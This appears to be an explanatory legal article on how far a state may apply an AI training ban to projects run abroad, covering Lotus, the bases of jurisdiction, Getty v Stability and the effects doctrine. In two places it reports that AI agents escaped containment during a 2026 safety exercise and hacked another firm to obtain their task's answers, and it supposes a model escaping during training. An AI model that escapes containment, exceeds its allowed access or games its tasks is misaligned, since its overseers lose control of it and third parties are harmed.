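# Extraterritorial jurisdiction over frontier AI projects in international law

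## Jurisdiction and the parts of an AI project

Extraterritorial jurisdiction is a state's authority to apply its law to people, property or conduct outside its borders. States use it often. The United States punishes American companies that bribe foreign officials, and many states apply their competition laws to foreign cartels that raise prices at home. No general treaty covers the subject. The rules come from customary international law, which develops from the settled practice of states and their belief that the law requires or allows that practice.

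A frontier AI project is an effort to train or improve one of the most capable AI models. It involves staff, chips, data, owners and the finished model, which may be in different countries. A government that wants to regulate or forbid the project may find that the computers are in one foreign state and the company's headquarters in another, while some of the staff are the government's own citizens. How far the government may apply its law to the project depends on which of these links international law recognizes as a basis for jurisdiction.

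### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Lawyers divide a state's authority into three kinds because different rules govern each. The commonly used definitions come from the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, published in 2018 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement is not binding, but in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, Cedric Ryngaert (2021) expects it to have influence outside the United States, as its predecessor did.

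Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's authority to make its law apply to persons or conduct. Adjudicative jurisdiction is the authority of its courts to hear a case. Enforcement jurisdiction is its authority to compel compliance by physical or official acts, such as arresting a fugitive or inspecting a building.

A state might forbid its citizens to train certain AI models anywhere in the world. Its legislature prescribes when it passes the law, its courts adjudicate when they try a citizen for breaking it, and its police enforce when they arrest her at the airport on her return. The police may not arrest her abroad unless the state where she works agrees, even though the home state has full authority to forbid what she does there.

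Adjudicative jurisdiction matters most in civil cases, where a court may hear a dispute and apply another state's law to it. According to the Restatement, customary international law places no general limit on this jurisdiction, though Ryngaert thinks it could. The disagreement is unlikely to matter much in a dispute over AI training, since a state that wanted to stop a project would rely on its own prohibitions and officials.

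### The *Lotus* case and the genuine connection

The leading judgment on how far prescriptive jurisdiction extends arose from a collision between two ships. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas in the Aegean. The collier sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. The *Lotus* sailed on to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and the collier's captain. A criminal court tried both for manslaughter and sentenced Demons to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. France protested that only French courts could try him, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

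In the Lotus case, France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law that gave it jurisdiction, while Turkey argued that it had jurisdiction unless a rule took it away. The judges of the Permanent Court of International Justice divided equally, and in September 1927 the President's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The Court held that states have "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws to acts abroad, subject only to specific prohibitions. But it also held that a state may not enforce its laws, or exercise its power in any other form, on another state's territory unless a rule permits it.

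Judge Loder, a former President of the court, dissented. He rejected the idea that "every door is open unless it is closed". He thought that, apart from a few exceptions that states have accepted, a state infringes another state's sovereignty when it applies its criminal law to what a foreigner does in that other state's territory.

Taken literally, the majority's principle would let any state ban AI training everywhere, and a state that objected would have to find a rule against the ban. Most lawyers now require more than the absence of a prohibition. Menno Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, accepts what the judges held about enforcement but finds that state practice does not support the rest, because a state needs a sufficient connection to a foreign event before it may legislate for it. Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, likewise finds that practice follows a 1935 Harvard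 research project, under which a state must base its law on a recognised ground of jurisdiction. The result in *Lotus* did not depend on the broad principle either. The judges treated the *Boz-Kourt* as equivalent to Turkish territory and reasoned that the offence had taken effect there, so Turkey had a solid link to the collision under either side's theory.

Under the modern requirement in section 407 of the Restatement (Fourth), customary international law permits a state to prescribe law if it has a "genuine connection" with what it wants to regulate. This moves the burden back towards the regulating state, but international law does not define the phrase. Ryngaert doubts, for example, that the United States may regulate a deal between foreigners just because the dollar payment passes through an American bank account. An engineer's command that crosses a server in a third country on its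 way to a data centre raises much the same doubt. Ryngaert also notes that states have seldom invoked the requirement against each other, so it is uncertain how much it rules out.

### The six traditional bases

In practice, a state almost always tries to show its connection on one of a few familiar bases. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists six, while Ryngaert counts five because he treats effects as an extension of territory.

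| Basis | Test | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Does the conduct, or a substantial part of it, take place in the state? | A robbery in the state's capital |
| Effects | Does conduct abroad have a substantial effect inside the state? | A foreign cartel that raises domestic prices |
| Nationality | Is the person or company acting abroad a national of the state? | A company that bribes foreign officials |
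| Passive personality | Is the victim of the conduct abroad a national of the state? | A terrorist killing |
| Protective principle | Do foreigners abroad direct their conduct against the state's security or another fundamental interest? | Counterfeiting the state's currency |
| Universal jurisdiction | Is the offence one of the few grave crimes that any state may prosecute? | Piracy or genocide |

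Passive personality adds little to a case against unfinished AI training, because it requires a victim and the training would be stopped to prevent there being any. States also rarely rely on it outside criminal law, and Ryngaert considers it arguably the most controversial basis for jurisdiction.

Fitting one of the headings does not by itself make a claim lawful. Kamminga calls the opposite view "far too simplistic", since some bases give much firmer support than others and governments pick whichever suits their policy. Several states may also have a good claim to regulate the same conduct, as France and Turkey both did, and customary law does not rank their claims. The previous Restatement, from 1987, held that international law obliged a state to weigh its own interests against those of other states. The Restatement that replaced it dropped this obligation, having found too little practice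 to support it.

### Training runs, and why some people want to halt them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that make it up, and training is the process of finding good values for them. The developer repeatedly runs data through the model, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. A training run is the long computation, on many chips, that does this. It produces a file of weights, which anyone who has it can copy and run on other suitable machines.

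One way to identify the largest training runs is by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations they need. A legal limit on this number is called a compute threshold. Biometric Update reported in 2025 on a bill in the US Congress that set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, while ten thousand of them working together would take just under four months. Training on that scale needs a data centre, which must be in some state's territory.

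With remote access, an engineer in one country can start, adjust or stop a training run on machines in another, and can copy out the weights when it ends. The company that operates the data centre may also be foreign. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects, or 48% when weighted by investment value, which the researchers used as a rough proxy for computing capacity. They could not identify an operator for about half of the projects, so these figures are first estimates, but they give some idea of how often a government could reach machines abroad through its country's companies.

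Supporters of a power to halt training fear that developers will build a system they cannot control. In 2026, for example, more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another firm, Hugging Face, to find the answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Sanders argued that it is irresponsible to let companies go further if their own leaders acknowledge that they are losing control. He compared the possible harm to the Chernobyl disaster or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’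 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Two other members of Congress had already proposed a narrower power in July. Their AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to throttle or shut down a deployed model that causes catastrophic harm, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defiance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. Supporters quoted by the Office of Ted Lieu, one of the two sponsors, point out that no law now guarantees that a company can shut down its most powerful system. But such an order comes after the model exists, when copies of the weights may already be in several places. A halt statute, a law that forbids or suspends AI training of a defined kind, would apply earlier, while the work still depends on a large installation that cannot easily move.

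The idea has opponents. President Trump describes AI as a race that the United States is winning and must keep winning. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. A company could avoid such a pause by training abroad. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world" through international agreements, coordination with allies and policies such as export controls. Because agreements take time and may fail, a government might want its own ban to apply abroad.

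### The running example

Suppose that state A passes a halt statute that bans training above a compute threshold. A company founded in A moves its seat to state C. It trains its next model in a data centre in state B, on chips designed by US firms. Engineers from states A and D work on the model, and some send instructions to the data centre from A. The company may later sell the model in A or use it only internally. A is the regulating state, and B, where the hardware is located, is the host state. A and C can each claim to be the company's home state.

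B has the clearest claim to regulate the training because the chips and the computation are on its territory. A's territorial claim covers what people do in A, which here means the instructions that some engineers send from there. A would have to argue that those instructions are a substantial part of the training, and it could no longer argue this if all the engineers left A.

Whether A can base jurisdiction on effects depends on what the company does with the model. If the company sells the model in A, A can cite the product's effects there, and it can also set conditions on the sale because the sale takes place on its territory. If the company keeps the model to itself, A has no sale to regulate. It would have to rely on the risk that the model will later cause harm in A, whereas the familiar effects cases concern harm that has already reached the market, such as higher prices.

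Jurisdiction based on nationality applies to each person separately. A can forbid its own citizens to take part, wherever they are, and D can do the same with its citizens. A cannot use this basis to regulate the engineers from D, although those who work from A are within its territorial jurisdiction. The company's nationality is harder to determine. The US law against foreign bribery covers businesses organised under US law or with their principal place of business in the United States, as Transnational Litigation Blog notes. Under a test like that, A keeps jurisdiction if the company moved its headquarters but still exists under A's law. If the company also reincorporated in C, A has little basis for nationality jurisdiction beyond the company's past ties to A. A might still be able to reach the project through the data centre. If a company from A operates it, A can regulate that company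 whatever the developer's nationality.

None of the six bases mentions where a product was designed, so the chips do not give the United States an obvious claim over the training. It would have to justify its rules on one of those bases, such as security, or argue that the chips' origin is itself a genuine connection. The second argument is possible, since Ryngaert regards the list of bases as open to additions, but he also observes that states tend to avoid relying on new ones.

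The protective principle and universal jurisdiction could cover the whole project, whoever works on it and wherever they are. To rely on the protective principle, a state would have to show that the company directs its training against that state's security or a comparable interest. This is hard to show when the company wants to build a product and is careless about the risk. Universal jurisdiction would require states to accept dangerous AI training as a crime of the same order as piracy or genocide, and they have not done so.

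All these claims concern A's authority to prescribe. Even if they all succeeded, A's inspectors could not enter the data centre in B without B's consent, and its police could not arrest an engineer in C without C's consent. Acting alone, A could arrest people who are in A, seize the company's property there and keep the model off its own market.

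## Training abroad directed from home territory

In the running example, the chips are in B but some of the engineers work in A, the state with the halt statute. When an engineer types a command in A that starts a computation in B, the conduct takes place in both states. A's territorial claim to regulate the training depends on how the law locates such conduct.

### Acts that cross a border

A state may apply its law to an act that begins on its territory and ends abroad (subjective territoriality) or one that begins abroad and ends on its territory (objective territoriality). If a man in state A shoots and kills someone across the border in state B, A can rely on subjective territoriality and B on objective territoriality. The *Lotus* judges used the reasoning of objective territoriality when they held that the offence had taken effect on the Turkish ship.

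Some national criminal codes combine the two in a ubiquity rule, which locates an offence both where the offender acted and where the harm occurred. Section 9 of the German Criminal Code is an example. It also applies German law to a person in Germany who takes part in an offence abroad, even if the act is lawful where it happens. With a similar rule, A could prosecute an engineer in A for assisting with training that B permits.

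These rules do not cover everything a person does at home in connection with a foreign act. According to *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), a report by Chinese and European legal experts, territorial jurisdiction follows a "constituent elements" approach, which requires at least one element of the offence to occur on the state's territory. An element is part of the offence's definition, so the prosecution has to prove it. For murder, the elements include the attack and the death, but not the purchase of the weapon. If no element occurs on the state's territory and the state relies only on harm felt there, it is using the effects doctrine, which some lawyers question outside economic law.

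The elements come from the statute, so A's choice of words partly decides whether it has a territorial claim.

### Which steps are part of the training?

Suppose A's statute simply forbids training a model using more than 10^26 operations. The computation that adjusts the weights takes place in B, so A has to show that something the engineers do in A is also part of the training.

An engineer in A who writes the training program is probably only preparing. The program changes no weights until someone runs it, and the company might use it for a smaller model that the statute allows. The answer could be different if the statute also forbade people to "develop" a model. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2023), an early ruling in an English copyright case, the High Court judge accepted that the claimants' case distinguished development from training. An expert witness had said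 that development included designing the network, followed by several stages of training and evaluation.

Sending the data from A to B is preparation too. A data set can sit in a data centre for months without anyone training a model on it. (Under copyright law the answer would be different, because there the copying of the data may itself be the forbidden act.)

A has a better argument when someone in A launches the job. The engineer sends a command, software in the data centre divides the work among the chips, and the computation begins. One would naturally say that she is training the model from her desk in A, just as the man in the earlier example kills from his own side of the border. On that reading, training begins in A and continues in B, so A can rely on subjective territoriality. A court could instead read "train" to mean only the computation, and then nothing in the definition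 would happen in A. The broader reading seems more convincing because the statute regulates what people do, and people train a model by launching a run.

The compute threshold makes this harder because the run has performed no operations at launch. On the ten thousand chips of the earlier calculation, it would pass the threshold almost four months later, and all the computation above it would take place in B. A would have to either treat the launch as the start of a single act that becomes unlawful later or punish it as an attempt.

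An engineer in A whose monitoring consists only of watching the error figures has no influence on the run. If her monitoring also includes restarting a failed run from a saved copy of the weights, or changing a setting while the run continues, her position is close to that of the person who launched it.

If someone copies the finished weights to A, A could claim objective territoriality by arguing that the model's arrival is the result of the offence, but the model already existed in B. A would have a stronger basis for jurisdiction if it banned people in its territory from importing or possessing the weights, which is an ordinary rule about conduct at home. However, such a rule would apply too late to stop the training.

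The decision to continue may matter more than any of the commands. Suppose the directors meet in A after three months, look at the results and agree to go past the threshold. If the machines are already running, training continues without a new command. The directors have not trained the model in the everyday sense, so A could probably hold them liable only under its general rules on taking part in an offence or on failing to stop something that one controls.

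### Statutes against directing or financing

State A could avoid most of these problems by forbidding people in A to direct such training, wherever the machines are. The forbidden act would then be giving the instruction, which happens entirely on A's territory, so A's claim to jurisdiction would depend little on where the chips are.

Launching or restarting the run would now clearly be an element of the offence. The directors' decision to continue would be one too, if the statute defines "directing" to include authorising a run or allowing it to continue. An engineer who only writes code or sends data is still preparing, unless A also prohibits assistance.

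A ban on financing works similarly. If an investor in A pays for a prohibited run, the payment is the offence and it begins in A, even if the investor never speaks to an engineer. This link is stronger than the one Ryngaert doubted, a dollar payment between foreigners, because the payer is in A.

The disadvantage of these bans is their narrower scope. They bind the engineer, director or investor in A, but do not make the training unlawful for colleagues in B and C. If someone in C can give the same command, the training run continues.

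### Foreign engineers and local chips

A's position is much stronger if the chips are in its own territory. Suppose the company had rented a data centre in A, and engineers in D ran the job over the internet. The computation would take place in A, so A could apply its statute to the engineers through objective territoriality, even if none of them had ever been to A. It could not arrest them in D, but it could send inspectors to the data centre and order the operator to shut down the machines.

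A frontier training run needs a large installation, and the state where it stands has an obvious interest in a project that might be dangerous. The location of a smaller operation, such as a website on a rented machine, may be accidental. As van Benthem and colleagues point out, people can place their data processing on an overseas server, and the country that hosts it may have little interest in what they do.

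### Servers and remote acts in cyberspace

Van Benthem and colleagues argue that the ordinary rules of jurisdiction apply to computer networks, and that a state can rely on them without first finding state practice specific to cyberspace. They find that cyberspace has not led to a fundamental rethinking of the rules, and cite a 2022 position paper by the Swedish government in support.

They see the emphasis shifting from where an act begins to where its results occur, for two main reasons. First, it is hard to establish where data is processed, since a cloud provider may divide the processing among servers in several countries. Second, a person can choose a more convenient law by choosing where the processing happens. Results are easier to identify, for example when a website is accessible in a country or someone there is injured. The EU's data protection law relies on objective territoriality,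 among other bases, and China's arguably does the same.

This change does not help A much, because a training run still under way in B has produced no such result in A. The reasons for the change are also less persuasive for frontier training. A customer of a large cloud provider often chooses the region where its machines are located, as Stability AI did in the English case, and leaves billing records that show the choice. Moving the machines also gains the company nothing if the statute applies where the engineer gives her commands, though she can move too.

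A command from A may also pass through network equipment in other countries on its way to B, usually by a route the engineer does not know. Those countries have no good claim to jurisdiction under the constituent elements approach, because carrying a message is not part of training a model or directing that training.

### Copyright and the Getty case

Copyright lawyers have already had to ask where AI training takes place. Poesen explains in *Which Country’s Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI* that, in the EU, the copyright law of country X protects only against infringements in X. It does not apply to copying that occurs when a developer downloads and stores works on a server in country Y. Training can involve several acts of copying, and a court generally has to locate each one separately.

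Rättzén (2024), in *Location Is All You Need*, calls it a loophole that a developer can train a model in a country that allows the copying, then sell it where the same training would have been unlawful. Rättzén thinks the EU's copyright duty for models trained abroad closes the loophole for models sold in the EU, but Poesen is not convinced. He also considers applying the law of the country where the copied works were stored or where the developer resides. He thinks both would only create new ways to choose a lenient law, because rights holders can move their works and developers can move their residence. He suggests looking at the effects of the infringement, or weighing several links together.

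An English court came close to deciding this question. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in January 2023, alleging that it had used millions of Getty's pictures without permission to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Although Stability is an English company with offices in London, Getty had to prove that copying took place in the UK, for example through downloads onto hardware there, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains.

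Stability replied that it had done all the training on rented Amazon machines in the United States. Its chief executive, who was based in the UK, said that no employee there had worked on training the model. The main researchers lived outside the UK and used the machines over the internet.

Stability asked the High Court in 2023 to reject the training claim without a trial. The judge thought Stability's evidence would, on its face, give "strong support" to a finding that no training had taken place in the UK, according to a legal article on Mondaq. But she let the claim continue because the evidence had gaps. Amazon's records showed data transfers between London and the United States that Stability had not fully explained, and its chief executive had said in interviews that he brought Ukrainian developers to the UK. She expected fuller evidence at trial, including on any "interventions" in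 the training by the UK team.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Getty's case did not improve much after Stability disclosed its documents, and the High Court refused a late amendment two months before the trial. Getty dropped the training claim in June 2025, shortly before closing submissions. The judge recorded Getty's acknowledgement that there was no evidence of training in the UK, but she made no finding about where it had taken place.

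University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) says Getty's claim failed because the computers used were abroad, even though Stability was a UK company with developers in the UK. This fairly describes how the claim ended. The case does not settle whether an engineer in London who runs a job on American machines is training a model in the UK. Stability's evidence was that it had no such engineer, and Getty's claim depended on where the copying happened, regardless of who gave the commands.

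The case is therefore most relevant to a halt statute that forbids only "training", and it has little bearing on a ban on "directing". It also concerns how far copyright law reaches, and international law may let a legislature go further. The case does show how hard it can be to prove where remote work was done. A government would have wider powers of investigation than Getty, but the records of who logged in to the machines may be in B, where its officials cannot seize them.

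Getty also argued that the finished model was an infringing copy that Stability had imported into the UK. The judge rejected this, but Getty obtained permission to appeal (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy", so it is unlikely to decide where training takes place.

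### Thin links and departing staff

A single remote command is a weak basis for regulating a large project. Suppose a training run lasts four months and an engineer from D restarts it once from a hotel in A. If this brought the whole project under A's law, every state from which a travelling engineer sent a command could claim to regulate it. One restart is hardly a substantial part of the training, and it probably does not give A a genuine connection with everyone else's work. A can reasonably apply its law to the engineer for the command she gave there. To claim more, it would have to show that people in A ran the job regularly or made the main decisions about it.

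The claim also depends on people staying in A. Rättzén observes that the servers and the people who do the training can move almost anywhere easily, though he knew of no developer that had yet moved them because of copyright law. The company in the running example has already moved its seat to C. It could ask its engineers in A to follow, or give their access to colleagues elsewhere, which might take only minutes. If an engineer moved to C and later came back, A could still prosecute her for commands she gave before she left. But A would have no territorial claim over commands she sent from C, and could regulate them only on another basis, such as her nationality.

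## Foreign training with effects at home

Suppose every engineer in A moves to C and the company reincorporates there. Nobody in A now works on, directs or pays for the project, but A's government still fears that the finished model will injure people in A. The government could invoke the effects doctrine, which requires only a substantial effect in A.

### Consequences without a local act

Unlike objective territoriality, the doctrine does not require any element of the offence to occur in the regulating state, as a 2006 annex to a United Nations International Law Commission report confirms. If companies in B agree to fix prices, the agreement is the offence, and the higher prices buyers pay in A are only its consequence.

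A's halt statute resembles the price-fixing law. The company commits the offence once the training run in B passes the compute threshold, whatever the model does later. A could instead punish anyone whose training causes deaths in A. The deaths would then be an element of the offence that occurs in A, but the statute would apply only after people had died.

H2O's *Territorial Principle*, a page of an online law casebook, quotes section 409 of the Restatement (Fourth). Under that section, international law recognises a state's jurisdiction to prescribe law for "conduct that has a substantial effect within its territory". That wording does not specify how likely the effect must be or how soon it must follow.

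In *Beyond Balancing*, Gerber considers effects-based jurisdiction incompatible with the premises of the traditional territorial view. Kamminga notes that Germany, France and the EU, as well as the United States, have relied on it, mostly in commercial cases, but that states do not agree on its precise contents.

The effects doctrine took hold in competition law for good reason. *Extraterritoriality under competition law* points out that a cartel does the same harm wherever its members meet, and that if only the state where they meet could act, consumers elsewhere would have no political say to counter the producers' lobby. People in A could make a similar complaint about the data centre, because they share the risk but cannot vote in B, which gets the investment and the tax revenue.

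### From *Alcoa* to *Intel*

The best-known source of the doctrine is *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), usually called *Alcoa*, a judgment of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. In 1931 aluminium producers from France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and Canada set up a Swiss company, the Alliance, to limit their output. Under a new agreement in 1936, a member that exceeded its quota paid a royalty that rose with the excess. The members agreed to count their exports to the United States towards the quotas. The US government sued the Canadian member, Aluminium Limited, under the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute.

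The judges called it "settled law" that a state may impose liability for foreign conduct with consequences at home, but they read the Sherman Act more narrowly. They observed that almost any cut in supply in Europe or South America might have repercussions in the United States, and they thought it safe to assume that Congress had not meant to forbid cuts that nobody intended to affect American trade. For the purposes of the case, they required both an intention to affect imports and an actual effect on them.

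The government proved that the agreement was intended to restrict imports, but could not prove that it had done so. Average yearly imports had risen from about 15 million pounds in 1932–35 to about 33 million after the new agreement, although they had fallen as a proportion of domestic production. The judges drew no conclusion from these figures and held that, once the government had proved intent, Aluminium Limited had to show that the agreement had not restricted imports. It failed to do so, according to findings in the case published by the U.S. Department of Justice. *Alcoa* is known for requiring an actual effect, but the company lost without proof of one.

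The US Supreme Court later adopted a similar test. As Transnational Litigation Blog notes, the Court held that the Sherman Act covers acts abroad if those responsible intended a substantial effect on the United States and caused one. Prosecutors have used the same reasoning in criminal cases. In *United States v. Nippon Paper* (1997), a Japanese company accused of fixing prices objected that it had acted only in Japan, but the appeals court let the prosecution continue.

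The European Court of Justice at first avoided relying on effects. In *A Ahlstrom Osakeyhtio And Others v Commission Of The European Communities* (1988), known as *Wood Pulp*, foreign producers had agreed on the prices of pulp that they sold in the European Community. The court held that jurisdiction depended on where the producers implemented their agreement, not where they had made it. They had implemented it inside the common market, so ordinary territoriality covered the case. This reasoning could help A if the company sold its model there, but not if the company trained the model in B and used it only internally, because it would then have implemented nothing in A.

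The European Court of Justice accepted effects as a separate basis for jurisdiction in *Intel v Commission* (2017). According to Competition Bulletin (2017), a lower EU court had already done so in 1999. *Intel* partly concerned the company's agreements with Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, about processors for delivery in China. The agreements were part of a strategy to keep notebooks with processors from Intel's rival AMD off the market worldwide, including in Europe. Intel argued that only the implementation test applied, and that the agreements affected too few computers in Europe to matter.

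The judges disagreed on both points. They held that international law allows the EU to apply its competition rules to foreign conduct whose effects in the EU are foreseeable, immediate and substantial. They made each part of this test fairly easy to meet. Effects only had to be probable to count as foreseeable, and they counted as immediate because Intel's strategy was capable of producing them. The judges looked at Intel's conduct as a whole to decide whether the effects were substantial, since separating the agreements from the strategy would be an "artificial fragmentation". The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, had wanted a closer examination of the effects the Lenovo agreements themselves could have, according to Inside Global Tech's *The European Court of Justice's Judgment in Intel* (2017).

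### Is a risk an effect?

If the model kills people in A or disables A's power grid, the training in B will clearly have had an effect in A, but while the training run is still under way, no such harm has occurred.

A could point to effects that the training may already have had, such as government spending on defences against the model and fear among its citizens. These effects are real, but A's government largely controls the spending. If such spending were grounds for jurisdiction, a state could gain jurisdiction over almost anything abroad by preparing for it.

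A would do better to argue that the risk is itself the effect, because the run makes people in A less safe today. The wording of section 409 gives this argument little support. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (1987) covered conduct that "has or is intended to have" a substantial effect. Section 409 uses only "has", which most naturally means an effect that already exists.

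The *Intel* judgment is more favourable to A. The judges spoke of probable effects, and at one point of "at least potential effects", so a state need not wait until the harm is complete. But they were considering the ordinary commercial effects of a large company's worldwide strategy, which was quite likely to affect sales in Europe. Nothing in their reasoning implies that they would have accepted a very small chance of a very large effect, which is what A has to rely on.

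Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a disaster that kills 1% of A's 50 million people. The disaster would kill 500,000, and the expected number of deaths is

500,000 × 1/10,000 = 50.

This is an average. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000 nobody in A dies, and in the remaining case half a million people do.

If a factory in state B were certain to poison 50 people in state A, few lawyers would deny that the effect was substantial. Governments also regulate to prevent unlikely disasters at home, for example by forbidding unsafe dams. If improbable harms could never count as "substantial", a state could act against a foreign cartel that raised the price of paper but not against a foreign project that might kill a large part of its population.

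On the other hand, the run is 99.99% certain to have no effect of this kind, and a court might find it odd to call an effect substantial when it will almost certainly not occur. The evidence is a bigger problem, because nobody can measure the chance of an AI disaster the way an economist can check a price rise against invoices. The expected number of deaths is 5,000 if the chance is 1 in 100, but 0.5 if it is 1 in a million. Informed people could disagree by that much, and A would be asking other states to accept its own estimate.

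Expected harm is probably a sensible measure of whether an effect is substantial, if A can defend the probability. A may also be able to count several runs together. If the company plans ten similar runs, the combined chance of a disaster is about 1 in 1,000, and the expected number of deaths is about 500. Since the *Intel* judges looked at a company's conduct as a whole, A could reasonably treat the ten runs as one programme. It would be harder for A to include the runs of rival companies, because they have no common strategy.

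### Laws that apply before the harm

States sometimes regulate foreign conduct before it harms anyone at home. The United Nations annex mentions laws that cover people who conspire or intend to import drugs, even if they have done nothing on the state's territory. Some US courts hold that constitutional fairness requires a link between a foreign defendant's conduct and the United States. An "anticipated" impact can be enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2016), although other courts reject the requirement.

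The drug smugglers have chosen the country where they want the drugs to arrive, and that purpose connects them with it before the shipment leaves. Similarly, a man who shoots at someone across a border and misses has still attempted murder in the other country. The company in B has no such purpose, and its managers may sincerely hope that the model never hurts anyone.

Merger control does not depend on a harmful purpose. Unijuris' *Gencor Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (2014) summarises the 1999 case in which the lower EU court accepted the effects test. The European Commission had prohibited a merger of South African mining businesses, and one objection was that the merger related to economic activities in South Africa. The court held that the EU's merger rules did not require the companies to be based or produce anything in the Community. Authorities prohibit a merger before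 it has harmed buyers because they expect that the merged company will face less competition and that buyers will eventually be worse off.

This precedent is useful for A because it allows a state to act on a prediction about foreign business conduct. But a competition authority predicts a result that it considers likely. In the drug cases the harm may be less likely, but the smugglers intend it. The harm from careless AI training is neither likely nor intended, so A would have to rely mainly on how many people could die, and it is not clear that this is enough.

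A can hardly cite environmental regulation of foreign conduct as settled practice, though it may seem a closer comparison because pollution and climate change also cross borders without anyone intending it. The United Nations annex says only that a state "may be tempted" to regulate foreign conduct that could harm the environment on its own territory or globally, and describes this as an area where extraterritorial jurisdiction may become more relevant.

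### Intent and intervening acts

A probably does not have to prove intent. The *Alcoa* judges excluded unintended effects because they thought Congress had not meant to cover them, but A's legislature could cover them expressly. Section 409 does not mention intent, and the EU test requires only foreseeability. A company that has published warnings about catastrophic risks from its own models would struggle to argue that those risks were unforeseeable. However, its warnings would show only that a disaster was foreseeable as a possibility, whereas the *Intel* judges spoke of an effect that the conduct "will have".

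The requirement that the effect be immediate is harder to meet, because training alone does not injure anyone. Some further event must occur after the training run to cause the harm in A.

Foreign training would affect A most directly if the model itself escaped during training or testing and attacked computers in A, because no other person would make a decision in between. Something similar happened in 2026, when agents broke out of OpenAI's safety exercise and hacked another firm, though the damage was far from catastrophic. In *Alcoa*, the judges said that an agent is "merely an animate means" of carrying out a principal's purposes, and that the principal may be liable for what the agent does. An escaped model is not carrying out its developer's purposes, so A would have to blame the company for failing to contain it.

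If the company releases the model after training, the release is a separate act. A could regulate it under the effects doctrine more easily than the training, because the release is closer to the harm. But if A waited until the release, copies of the weights might already be out of its reach. To justify stopping the training run, A would need evidence that the company was likely to release the model, such as a launch plan.

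When someone outside the developer's control steals or misuses a model, the harm also depends on that person's choice. In the *Intel* case, Intel cited an earlier judgment, *InnoLux*, in which the lower court had thought the link with the European market too weak if producers first sold their components to unrelated buyers outside Europe. The argument failed because Intel's deals with Lenovo served Intel's own worldwide strategy. A thief or terrorist who misuses a model is not part of the developer's strategy. A's better argument is that the developer knew someone would try to steal the weights and left them badly protected. The law often holds people responsible for failing to guard something dangerous, even if a stranger does the damage. Still, the effect is less direct than in any of the competition cases, and many courts would probably not call it immediate.

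### A risk to every state

If the disaster killed 1% of people everywhere, the run in B would cause about 8,000 expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. A's 50 would be about 0.6% of them. Every other state could make the same calculation for its own population and forbid the run on the same grounds. Each could also regulate any other foreign project that carries a small global risk, perhaps including a virus laboratory. If A has its own AI developers, it would have to accept that rival states could ban those developers' work too. The judges in *Alcoa* had a similar worry about cuts in the world's supply of goods, so they excluded unintended repercussions.

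Overlapping jurisdiction is normal, as State A might answer. When a worldwide cartel raises prices in many countries, each may punish it for the harm to its own market. But those states can act separately, because each can fine the cartel for domestic sales alone. An order to halt a training run cannot be divided in this way. If the company obeys State A, the run stops for everyone, including states that wanted the model.

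In practice, few states could make a foreign company obey. Li (2022), in *Reconceiving Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*, observes that some people welcome extraterritorial law as a way to address global problems without international consensus, while it reminds others of imperialism. A rule that every state may invoke but only the most powerful can enforce would strengthen the comparison to imperialism.

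State A could limit its claim to cases where it is more exposed than other states. For example, the company might plan to run most copies of the model in A's data centres, or A's hospitals and banks might depend on software that the model will maintain. This would give A a link that most states lack, which the genuine connection test seems to require. But the argument works only for limited disasters. If an uncontrolled model could kill people everywhere, A is no more exposed than any other state, so the argument is weakest for the disasters A has most reason to prevent.

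Requiring a direct causal path could also limit the number of states that could claim jurisdiction. A would have to show how the training run in B could lead to harm in A, for example because the developer gives the model access to A's computer networks during testing. This requirement is sensible because it gives other governments something more definite to examine than a general fear. But a model with internet access can reach computers in almost every country, so A should point to a more specific connection than internet access alone.

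A high threshold instead limits the number of projects covered. If A's law applied only to the few runs that could plausibly produce a catastrophic model, most foreign developers and the virus laboratory could ignore it. But each state would still have a claim over those few runs. A would do best to combine the threshold with evidence of special exposure or a specific path to harm. If the company trained a model above the threshold and tested it on the computers that run A's power grid, A would have a respectable claim under the effects doctrine even before anything went wrong. If the company kept the same model on an isolated network in B, A could cite little more than the risk it shares with every other state.

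## Conditions on access to the home market

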